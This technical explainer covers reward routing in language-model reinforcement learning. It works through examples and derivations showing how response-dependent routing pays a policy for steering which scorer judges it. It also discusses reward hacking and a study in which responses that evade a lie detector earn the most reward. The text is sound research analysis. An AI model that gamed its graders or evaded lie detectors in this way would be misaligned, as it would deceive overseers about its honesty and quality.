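# Routing rewards on the prompt or on the model's response in language model training

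## What is the difference between routing on the prompt and routing on the response?

Reward routing is a step in training large language models in which a rule or a second model picks which of several scoring methods to use on each of the model's answers. A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and writes another, the response. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then train it further to make it usable as an assistant. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The routing rule can look at the prompt alone or also at the response, in which case the words the model writes help determine which scorer is used.

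In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, but in the standard set-up for language models, a response does not determine the next prompt (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). One prompt and one response therefore make a complete episode, and the whole response receives a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. A reward source is anything that supplies this number, such as a program that checks a calculation, a classifier for dangerous content, a human labeller, or another language model acting as judge. Very often it is a reward model, a network trained on comparisons between pairs of responses to give the better one a higher score.

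### Why developers use several sources

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. The training recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses different rewards for these two kinds of task. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to compare mathematical results with known answers and a compiler to run code against test cases. For general requests, they trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen that, in large-scale training, these models are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward without the quality that the reward was meant to measure. For the same reason, they used preference rewards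 only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Using a checker for every prompt fails on conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts and the rewards separately. With a reward model, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose from 34.3 after training on mathematics prompts to 61.2 after training on chat prompts. With a checker, chat quality stayed low regardless of the prompts. But replacing the checker with a reward model on mathematics prompts reduced mathematical accuracy only slightly. The checker's advantage seems to be more that it is hard to fool over a long training run than that the model learns something different from it.

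Safety adds another source of reward, but using it alone can damage the model. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model only on harmful prompts, with a reward for harmless output. Such a reward can give full marks to refusals, irrelevant remarks and blank responses. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless questions too. They then added harmless prompts and scored the responses to those with a preference model. This gave a better trade-off between safety and needless refusal than using a single preference model for every prompt, at least for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 prompts.

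### The two designs in symbols

Number the sources $r_1, r_2$ and so on, and let $k$ be the router, the rule that returns the number of the source to use. Under prompt-only routing $k$ takes the prompt as its only input, and the reward that the policy receives is

$$R(x,y) = r_{k(x)}(x,y).$$

Under response-dependent routing $k$ takes the response as well:

$$R(x,y) = r_{k(x,y)}(x,y).$$

In both cases, $R$ is the composite reward, the single function formed by combining the router and the sources. Under either design, the chosen source must read the response to score it, so the two designs differ only in the router's input.

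Most published recipes with several reward sources route on the prompt, often without a separate router, because whoever assembles the training data does the routing. In DeepSeek-R1, each general query belongs to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model is used. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) pairs each checkable prompt with a verifier for its task. *SAVeR²* (2026) keeps a pool of harmful prompts and a pool of reasoning prompts, each with its own reward functions. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines one reward for harmful prompts and another for benign ones. Some recipes also have reward terms that apply to every response and so involve no choice of source. Kim and colleagues multiply every reward by a format check, and Guo and colleagues add a reward on all their data for staying in one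 language.

Routing on the response is less common, though Meta used it for its Llama 2 chat models, with a rule that included the response's safety score.

Both designs are functions that take a prompt and a response and return a number, which is all the training algorithm needs. Prompt-only routing is the special case of response-dependent routing in which $k$ does not depend on $y$. The designs differ in which scores training compares. Prompt-only routing uses one source to score every response to a given prompt, while under response-dependent routing, training can compare two responses to the same prompt using scores from different sources.

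Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the policy writes two answers. The full answer names bleach with ammonia and bleach with acids, explains that both release toxic gas, and tells the user to leave the room and air it out if this happens. The vague answer warns that cleaning products can be hazardous and urges care. Two reward sources score each answer from 0 to 1. The helpfulness source gives the full answer 0.6 and the vague one 0.3. The safety source gives the full answer 0.9 because it may prevent an accident, and the vague one 0.8 because it does no harm.

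A prompt-only router might send this question to either source, and the full answer wins in both cases. Suppose instead that a response-dependent router sends answers that mainly inform to the helpfulness source and answers that mainly caution to the safety source. The full answer then gets 0.6 and the vague answer gets 0.8, so the vague answer wins even though both sources rate it below the full answer.

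### From scores to a changed policy

A reward of 0.6 means little by itself. The training algorithm needs to know whether 0.6 is good for this prompt, and a common way to find out is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the chosen source scores each one. The algorithm takes the average score of the group as a baseline and subtracts it from each response's reward. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A response above the baseline becomes more probable and a response below it less so. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, Guo and colleagues groups of 16, and Kim and colleagues groups of 8. A group of two is enough for the household-chemicals question:

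| Routing | Full answer | Vague answer | Group baseline | Full answer minus baseline | Vague answer minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only, helpfulness source | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Prompt-only, safety source | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Response-dependent | 0.6 (helpfulness) | 0.8 (safety) | 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the pushes the same size in all three rows, so only their direction differs. In the last row, training moves the policy towards vague warnings, which is a first example of the incentive to steer.

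The subtraction also removes any constant offset in a source's scores. If every score from the safety source rises by 5, the baseline under prompt-only routing also rises by 5, so the update doesn't change. Under response-dependent routing, an offset can change which answer scores higher. If every safety score in the example drops by 0.3, the vague answer falls to 0.5, below the full answer's 0.6, even though neither source's ranking has changed.

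This matters more because the usual reward models have no natural zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the standard Bradley–Terry model of preference data depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, therefore fit any set of comparisons equally well. In DeepSeek-R1, the helpfulness model learned from pairs and the safety model from single responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", so there is no reason to expect a score of 0.6 to mean the same thing from both. Their scores don't need to be comparable in that recipe, because only one of the two models scores each query.

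A router can read the responses without sending the two responses in a comparison to different reward models. BayesianRouter, which Wu and Lu (2025) present in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, reads the prompt and a pair of responses, because a reward model's reliability depends on the content of both. It then sends the whole pair to one reward model. LASER, the earlier system that Wu and Lu set out to improve, gave its router only the prompt. BayesianRouter could still send different pairs written for the same prompt to different reward models.

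### The charge for drifting

Left to itself, the algorithm would push the policy towards high reward without limit. Developers therefore usually charge it for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The charge is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Averaged over prompts, the policy then maximises

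$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to Lambert, a larger value holds the model near its starting point, and a smaller one gives the optimiser more freedom to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps those responses varied.

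The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Reducing $\beta$ greatly amplifies differences in reward. In the last row of the table, the vague answer's reward is 0.2 higher than the full answer's. Compared with the reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the vague answer against the full one by about 7 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.02$. A bonus that depends on the prompt alone has no effect because it multiplies every response's weight by the same number, which the rescaling cancels.

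The strength of the penalty varies considerably in practice. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient to 0.04. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for mathematical reasoning with tools, drops the penalty to encourage exploration. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, GRPO without the penalty collapsed when reward was sparse and came only at the end, with errors rising as training went on. Those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty tied them to a recent snapshot of the policy instead of a fixed reference model, so the result does not carry over directly to chat assistants. Depending on the settings, the penalty can strongly limit how far the policy exploits a fault in the composite reward, or not limit it at all.

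### Fresh responses and fixed pairs

GRPO is a form of on-policy training, in which the policy generates new responses throughout training and the reward sources score them. In off-policy training, the policy learns from responses that another model, or an earlier version of itself, generated beforehand. Many papers call these online and offline training.

The best-known off-policy method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, usually from the reference model, and a labeller marks the better one in each pair. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with both measured against the reference model, and $\beta$ again controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference model. DPO has the same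 KL-penalised objective but needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) attributes the appeal of such methods to the cost and complexity of the on-policy procedure.

Suppose the two answers about household chemicals are a pair in a fixed dataset. If the response-dependent router supplied the labels, the wrong answer is marked as preferred, and DPO will train the policy to prefer it. The damage is limited because no reward source scores what the policy writes afterwards. On-policy training has no such limit. As the policy shifts towards vague warnings, it writes new kinds of warning. The router sorts these too, and the next update moves the policy towards whichever kind scores best.

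Developers accept the exposure because fresh responses tend to train better models. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, drawn from either the initial model or the current policy. The two performed similarly early in training, but the version with fresh answers did clearly better once the policy had moved away from its starting point. DPO can also benefit from fresh responses. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), the policy wrote 25 responses per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones formed a new training pair. Training on these pairs improved a policy that had already gone through ordinary DPO, with no additional human data. Wu and Lu also use fresh responses at every step of DPO, so the name DPO alone doesn't indicate whether a policy's changes in wording affected its later training.

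## What does a router gain by reading the response?

A prompt shows the topic of a conversation, but not whether a particular answer is dangerous or whether a particular reward model can judge that answer well. A user who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix might get a warning or directions for filling a room with toxic gas. A router that reads only the prompt sends both answers to the same reward source.

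Developers increasingly judge safety by the model's answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which training penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and also rewards helpfulness. Refusal training had relied on judging the user's intent, which works badly for questions with both innocent and harmful uses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same shift towards judging outputs across recent work on safety training. This supports reading the answer but doesn't require a router to do it, because reward sources already read the answer, and a single reward that combines safety and helpfulness can penalise the gas recipe. The stronger case for a router that reads responses is that reward models make mistakes, and which of them is mistaken depends partly on the answers.

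### Same prompt, different error rate

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model, a kind of reward model that reads two responses together and predicts how much better one is than the other. They tested it on RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts, each with three good responses and three bad ones in different styles. Pairing every good response with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy when the better response has the more elaborate style and hard when the worse one does.

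The preference model picked the better answer in 87.2% of easy comparisons, 72.0% of normal ones and 44.9% of hard ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. All three levels use the same prompts, so no rule that reads only the prompt could have separated the comparisons this model gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

Training makes the problem worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that as the policy changes, it inevitably writes responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A router that reads only the prompt cannot detect this shift.

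### How far the prompt alone can go

Some systems do well without reading the response. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built one called ArmoRM, which they present in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It scores each response on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and adds up the scores with weights that a small network sets:

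$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y).$$

Here $r'_i$ is the score for quality $i$ after a correction for the tendency to favour long answers, and the weights $g_i$ are never negative and sum to one. ArmoRM blends its sources instead of choosing one, and its weighting network takes only the prompt as input. Its designers reasoned that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe answer, but matters little when a user wants help with mathematics. Using the prompt also adds almost no computation, because the model already has to process it to score the response.

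Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on a simpler reward model. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the simpler model scored 83.6. But the researchers changed the training data and the form of the scores as well as the weighting, and did not report results for a version with fixed weights or with weights that depend on the response. The result shows that prompt-only weighting can be part of a good reward model, but not how much it contributes.

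*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing among separate reward models as a bandit problem, in which a learner must find the best of several options by trying them. For each batch of 16 prompts, it averages the policy's internal representations of the prompts, and a method called LinUCB uses this average to predict how useful each of four reward models will be. LinUCB adds a bonus for reward models whose usefulness is more uncertain, then picks the one with the highest total. The chosen model ranks the policy's responses, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. LinUCB then uses the training loss to measure how good the choice was.

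The policy trained with LASER averaged 76.32% on three reasoning tests, compared with 75.13% when trained with the best of the four reward models alone. On ordinary user requests, LASER learned to use one reward model for about half of the mathematics prompts and to use two others more often for creative writing.

The gains on the reasoning tests may not have come from reading the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Exp3, a bandit method that chooses a reward model using only past results. Exp3 did slightly worse on one test and slightly better on the other two. Each test covers a fairly narrow range of questions, so a single reward model may work well for most of its prompts.

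### BayesianRouter step by step

Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter reads the response. It first learns from human judgements which reward models to trust, then keeps learning while the policy trains.

For the first stage, Wu and Lu ran four small reward models on 50,402 pairs of responses for which people had already marked the better one. They recorded which models agreed with the human label on each pair. A small language model then encodes the prompt with the first response as a vector $e$ and the prompt with the second as $e'$. The router combines their sum and their absolute difference:

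$$h = \mathrm{MLP}\big([\,e + e'\,;\ |e - e'|\,]\big),$$

where MLP is a small neural network. Swapping the two responses leaves $h$ unchanged, which makes sense because the router has to predict who will judge the pair correctly, not which response is better.

The router also learns a vector for each reward model. Its main training task uses pairs on which one reward model was right and another wrong, and the router learns to score the correct model higher. A second task, predicting whether each model is right or wrong, lets it learn from the remaining pairs too.

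The second stage runs during the policy's training:

1. The policy writes six responses to each of 16 prompts, and these form 64 pairs.
2. The router computes $h$ for each pair.
3. For each reward model $n$, the router draws a weight vector $w_n$ from a normal distribution and picks the model with the largest $h^\top w_n$. This is Thompson sampling. A model with an uncertain record sometimes draws a high score and so gets a trial. The first stage's vectors set the starting averages of these distributions.
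4. The chosen reward model marks the better response in the pair, and the policy trains on that label with DPO.
5. The router updates the distribution of the chosen model. Its feedback is the batch's average DPO loss minus the loss on that pair, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Reward models can differ greatly in scale, but this causes no problem here because one model judges the whole pair. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying how reward models work internally, measured score gaps of 4 to 10 units between better and worse responses for one popular reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

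The feedback in the last step is an odd measure of quality, because the DPO loss is low when the policy, relative to the reference model, already favours the response labelled better. A wrong label can therefore produce good feedback if the policy already favours the same response. Nguyen and colleagues, who use the negative loss in much the same way, argue that a low loss means the reward model has given clear and consistent rankings. When they replaced the loss with a signal based on the correct answers, the policy's average accuracy fell by more than two points. Using the policy's loss also lets the policy influence which reward model the router chooses later.

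### What the results show about reading the response

Wu and Lu compared the trained policies on five tests, two of which are in the table. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often a judge prefers the trained policy's answers to the starting model's, and GSM8K measures accuracy on grade-school math. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the routers chose reward models for 2,939 pairs with known human labels.

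| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | GSM8K | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of reward model | 58.39 | 73.46 | 84.48 |
| LASER | 60.50 | 74.00 | 85.54 |
| Best single reward model in each column | 61.86 | 74.53 | 87.65 |
| BayesianRouter, second stage only | 60.99 | 74.37 | 85.68 |
| BayesianRouter, first stage only | 61.61 | 74.68 | 87.92 |
| BayesianRouter, both stages | 63.23 | 75.66 | 88.23 |

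The full BayesianRouter came first on all five tests. Its margins over the best single reward model are small, about 11 of 805 prompts on AlpacaEval-2 and 15 of 1,319 problems on GSM8K, and Wu and Lu give no error ranges for them.

These figures don't isolate the value of reading the response. Besides reading only the prompt, LASER picks one reward model for a whole batch, uses a different bandit method from BayesianRouter and starts with no human-labelled data. Batching may matter little, since Nguyen and colleagues got similar results when they routed one prompt at a time. The bandit method may matter more, because Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. They report no version of BayesianRouter that reads only the prompt.

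The nearest substitute is the version of BayesianRouter without the first stage, which reads both responses, routes each pair separately and uses Thompson sampling. It beats LASER by only 0.49 points on AlpacaEval-2 and 0.37 on GSM8K, so most of BayesianRouter's advantage seems to depend on the human-labelled pairs. A prompt-only router trained on the same pairs might have gained from them too. Nguyen and colleagues trained a prompt-only classifier on labelled data, and it did no better than choosing reward models at random, but they had only about 2,400 training examples, roughly a twentieth of what Wu and Lu used.

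The first stage on its own also generalised poorly. On new pairs from one of the datasets used to train the router, the reward model it chose was right 90.31% of the time, against 81.43% for the best single model. On pairs from a different dataset, RewardBench 2, it was right 87.92% of the time, against 87.65% for the best single model, a difference of about eight pairs. Wu and Lu had removed pairs that all four models got wrong, so a perfect router would have scored 100% on both datasets.

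A simple lookup table might have done better than BayesianRouter's first stage on RewardBench 2, which sorts its questions into categories such as mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. Using the best single reward model for each category would have beaten the first stage in four of the five, with 90.05% against 86.83% in mathematics. That table can't be built without hindsight, but it uses only the category, which a prompt often reveals. Reading the responses gave the router more information, but it had not learned to use that information well on unfamiliar data.

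The policy also had little freedom to exploit the router. In online DPO, a reward model only marks which of two responses is better, so a higher score brings no extra benefit. Wu and Lu trained for a single pass through the prompts with $\beta = 1$, which constrains the policy much more than the 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used. They suggest that BayesianRouter could also help reinforcement learning methods that maximise a numerical reward, but didn't test this.

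### Asking a better judge when the reward model is unsure

A router can also read the responses to decide when a cheap reward model needs help from an expensive one. Xu and colleagues use their preference model for most comparisons and pass the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict. If $p$ is the preference model's predicted difference between two responses, $u$ its uncertainty and $J$ the judge's verdict, the score for the pair is

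$$\tilde p(x,y_1,y_2)=\begin{cases}p(x,y_1,y_2) & \text{if } u(x,y_1,y_2)\le \bar u,\\ J(x,y_1,y_2) & \text{if } u(x,y_1,y_2)>\bar u.\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\bar u$ controls how many pairs go to the judge.

Two responses can be hard to compare because they are almost equally good, and a better judge may not help with that. Xu and colleagues therefore define $u$ by how far a pair lies from the preference model's training data, because a judge with broader knowledge is more likely to do better on unfamiliar pairs. They measure uncertainty on pairs because ordinary reward models have no natural zero. If several models scored a single response, their scores could differ only because of their offsets, and this would look like uncertainty.

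They compared this rule with one that sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random. On RM-Bench, the results were:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent (%) | Accuracy, random pairs sent (%) | Time, uncertain pairs sent (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1,113 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 |
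| All | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 |

The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, but routing by uncertainty still saves time. Sending the judge the most uncertain 26.7% of pairs took 2,200 seconds and nearly matched the accuracy of sending it a random 44.1%, which took 2,615 seconds. Combining the preference model and the judge can also be more accurate than using either alone. On RewardBench's chat questions, the preference model scored 95.8% and the judge 95.5%, while the combination scored 98.3% when the judge received the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs across the whole benchmark.

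Random routing is a weak baseline, though, and routing by topic might have been a stronger one. The judge's largest advantage on RM-Bench was in mathematics and code. Sending it every pair in those two areas and no others would give an average of about 85.5%. That would probably take more calls than the uncertainty rule's 44.1%, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but much of the available gain comes from the topic, which is usually clear from the prompt. As with BayesianRouter, there is no comparison with a router trained for the same job on the prompt alone.

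Unlike Wu and Lu, Xu and colleagues tested their router in reinforcement learning. The policy generated four responses to each of 19,456 prompts, which made six pairs per prompt. Each response's reward relative to the group was its average advantage over the other three. That average could mix scores from the preference model with verdicts from the judge, which counted as +2, 0 or −2.

On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 28.1% without the judge to 29.8% when the judge handled 18.3% of pairs. With random routing at a similar rate, it was 28.5%. The error ranges are about two points either way, so the differences are too small to show that choosing judge calls better improved the policy, though the improvement in judging accuracy is much clearer.

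The rule also fails when the preference model is confident and wrong, because it doesn't send those pairs to the judge. Even with 44.1% of pairs sent to the judge, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons was 65.3%, compared with 78.9% when the judge evaluated every pair. Better uncertainty estimates could close some of that gap, and *RewardUQ* (2026) tests how the design and training of reward models affect their quality. A lie detector could also trigger a call to a stronger judge.

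Developers can use the same information without switching sources. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives each score an uncertainty range and treats wide ranges as noise when it computes GRPO updates. This helps because GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which can amplify the least reliable scores.

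## Why does response-dependent routing reward the policy for steering the choice?

When a router reads the response, the policy can raise its reward in two ways. It can write an answer that its source scores higher, or it can write an answer that the router sends to a source with higher scores. The training algorithm receives only one number per response, so it reinforces both kinds of gain alike. The responses to a prompt that the router sends to one source form a branch. Reinforcing the second kind of gain shifts the policy's responses towards the branch with higher scores, and this shift is called steering. The term does not imply awareness or intention.

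### The policy that training aims for

In symbols, the optimum of KL-penalised training, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for DPO, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ normalizes the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists and control theorists knew this distribution long before researchers rediscovered it for language models.

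The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it in full. Taking logarithms of the formula above and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimum:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substitute this into the training objective for any policy $\pi$. The reference model cancels, which leaves

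$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the single best policy, and its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

The proof doesn't require $R$ to come from one source or to change smoothly from one response to the next, so it also holds for a composite reward that jumps when a small change in wording sends the response to a different source.

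### The odds of one branch against another

Suppose the router splits the responses to a prompt into branch $A$, scored by $r_A$, and branch $B$, scored by $r_B$. The probability that the optimal policy writes a response in $A$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses there:

$$\pi^*(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \sum_{y \in A} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_A(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

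The sum equals the reference model's probability of landing in $A$ times the average of the exponential factor over the responses that the reference model writes there:

$$\pi^*(A \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{Z(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r_A/\beta} \mid A\big].$$

Branch $B$ has the same expression with its own source. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of $A$ against $B$, and $Z(x)$ drops out:

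$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r_A/\beta} \mid A\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r_B/\beta} \mid B\big]}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the reference model's existing preference between the two branches. The second compares the rewards in the two branches, each scored by its own source. No term measures how $r_B$ would have scored the responses in $A$, or how $r_A$ would have scored those in $B$. If $r_A$ gives higher scores than $r_B$ for the same responses, the optimal policy moves towards $A$ even when the two sources would rank all responses the same way.

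A change of notation makes the payment easier to read. Define the value of a branch as

$$V_A = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r_A/\beta} \mid A\big],$$

and $V_B$ likewise. Training then multiplies the reference odds by $\exp\big((V_A - V_B)/\beta\big)$. By the same identity that gave $\beta \log Z(x)$ above, $V_A$ is the best penalised reward available to a policy that writes only responses in $A$, with the penalty measured from the reference model's responses in that branch. The optimal policy favours the branch in which it could do better.

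$V_A$ lies between the average and the maximum score in the branch. It approaches the maximum when $\beta$ is small and stays close to the average when $\beta$ is large, because the policy then can't move far enough to concentrate on the highest-scoring responses. The odds therefore depend on both the level and the spread of a source's scores. Suppose $r_B$ gives 0.5 to every response in its branch, while $r_A$ gives 0.3 to half of the responses in its branch and 0.7 to the rest. The averages are equal, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of $A$ rise by a factor of 3.8.

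The developer may want this if the responses scored 0.7 really are better. If the differences are reward model errors, the policy moves towards the source that makes larger errors and, within that branch, towards the responses that the source scores too high. A router that sends each response to the source that scores it most accurately would reduce the errors, but the formula would still apply to those that remain.

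### Adding a constant to one source

Adding a constant $c$ to every score from $r_A$ doesn't change the policy under prompt-only routing, because the rescaling cancels any bonus that depends only on the prompt.

Under response-dependent routing, the constant reaches only the responses in $A$. The rescaling no longer cancels it, and the odds of $A$ against $B$ grow by

$$e^{c/\beta}.$$

For example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, the constant is 0.2, and the two branches have equal value before the change. If the reference model writes 10% of its responses in $A$, the odds of $A$ are 1 to 9. The constant multiplies those odds by 7.4, which raises the share of $A$ to about 45%. No response has become better, and the responses within each branch keep their old probabilities relative to one another. The only effect is that the policy writes many more responses that go to $A$.

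The same constant has very different effects at other penalties:

| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds of $A$ | Share of $A$, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

The third row uses the coefficient from *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001 would leave essentially nothing outside $A$.

The exponential is a general feature of the objective, so it also affects training with a single reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to explain why reinforcement learning so often makes a model's responses less varied. Under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies and reaches a similar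 conclusion. As $\beta$ shrinks, the objective eventually favors the policy with the higher reward, even if the advantage is small and that policy is further from the base model.

How often the policy enters a branch still depends on the reference model's probabilities. As *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* observes, two responses with equal reward keep their reference odds whatever the value of $\beta$. A branch that the reference model almost never enters needs a reward advantage that is large relative to $\beta$ before it becomes common. If the branch starts at one response in a million, the constant of 0.2 raises it to about seven in a million at $\beta = 0.1$, but to 99.8% of responses at $\beta = 0.01$. A rare branch therefore stays rare only if the KL penalty is strong enough.

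### Where the constants come from

Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so they contain an arbitrary constant even if nobody adds one deliberately. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. Each model could have its own constant for each prompt, which made the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. They added a term to the reward models' training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

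Centring of this kind fixes the offset, but average rewards can still differ between branches. It places zero midway between the responses in a source's training pairs, and the router may send that source only responses that fall on one side of zero. Suppose developers train a safety model on pairs that set a careful warning against a recipe for toxic gas. After centring, warnings score above zero and recipes score below it. If the router then sends the safety model only warnings, almost everything in its branch scores above zero, while a helpfulness model that receives a mixture of good and bad explanations averages close to zero. The policy can then gain reward by writing warnings, even though both models are centred. Eisenstein and colleagues used centring for a less demanding purpose, comparing the scores that several models gave to the same response.

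The scale of a source's scores also causes trouble. Under prompt-only routing, doubling a source's scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because the optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same point when it absorbs $\beta$ into the reward. The policy drifts further from the reference model on prompts routed to that source, but towards responses the source already scored higher. GRPO removes even this effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which doubles along with the scores.

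Under response-dependent routing, rescaling one source also shifts the policy's choice of branch. If both sources give 0.5 to everything they score, neither branch has a reward advantage. Doubling $r_A$ gives $A$ an advantage of 0.5, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of $A$ by 148. If both sources give −0.5 instead, doubling $r_A$ divides the odds by 148. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary for many reward models. The scales can also differ greatly, as the measurements in *reward-lens* showed.

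Sometimes the gap is part of the design. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, study a procedure in which a lie detector determines which labeller's verdict counts. If the detector flags a response, an expensive labeller who can recognise deception reviews it. Otherwise the verdict of a cheap labeller, who prefers the deceptive answer, stands. A lie that the detector misses earns a reward of 2, an honest answer earns 1 and a lie that it catches earns −1. Cundy and Gleave state that the procedure doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because undetected deception still earns the most.

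Under the branch formula, how far the policy shifts toward undetected lies depends on $\beta$. Suppose a policy trains directly on these numbers, and its reference model writes one undetected lie for every 99 honest answers. Training multiplies the odds of an undetected lie over an honest answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The share of undetected lies among these two kinds of response rises from 1% to about 2.7% at $\beta = 1$, and to 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$. The reward favors undetected lies in both cases, but at $\beta = 1$ the policy still gives mostly honest answers.

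### A constant added on purpose

Developers of reasoning models often want one branch to receive a higher reward. These models usually write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, which wastes time on easy problems, so developers commonly let the model skip the reasoning and give it a bonus when it does. The first token (unit of text) in the response determines which reward applies, so this is the simplest form of response-dependent routing.

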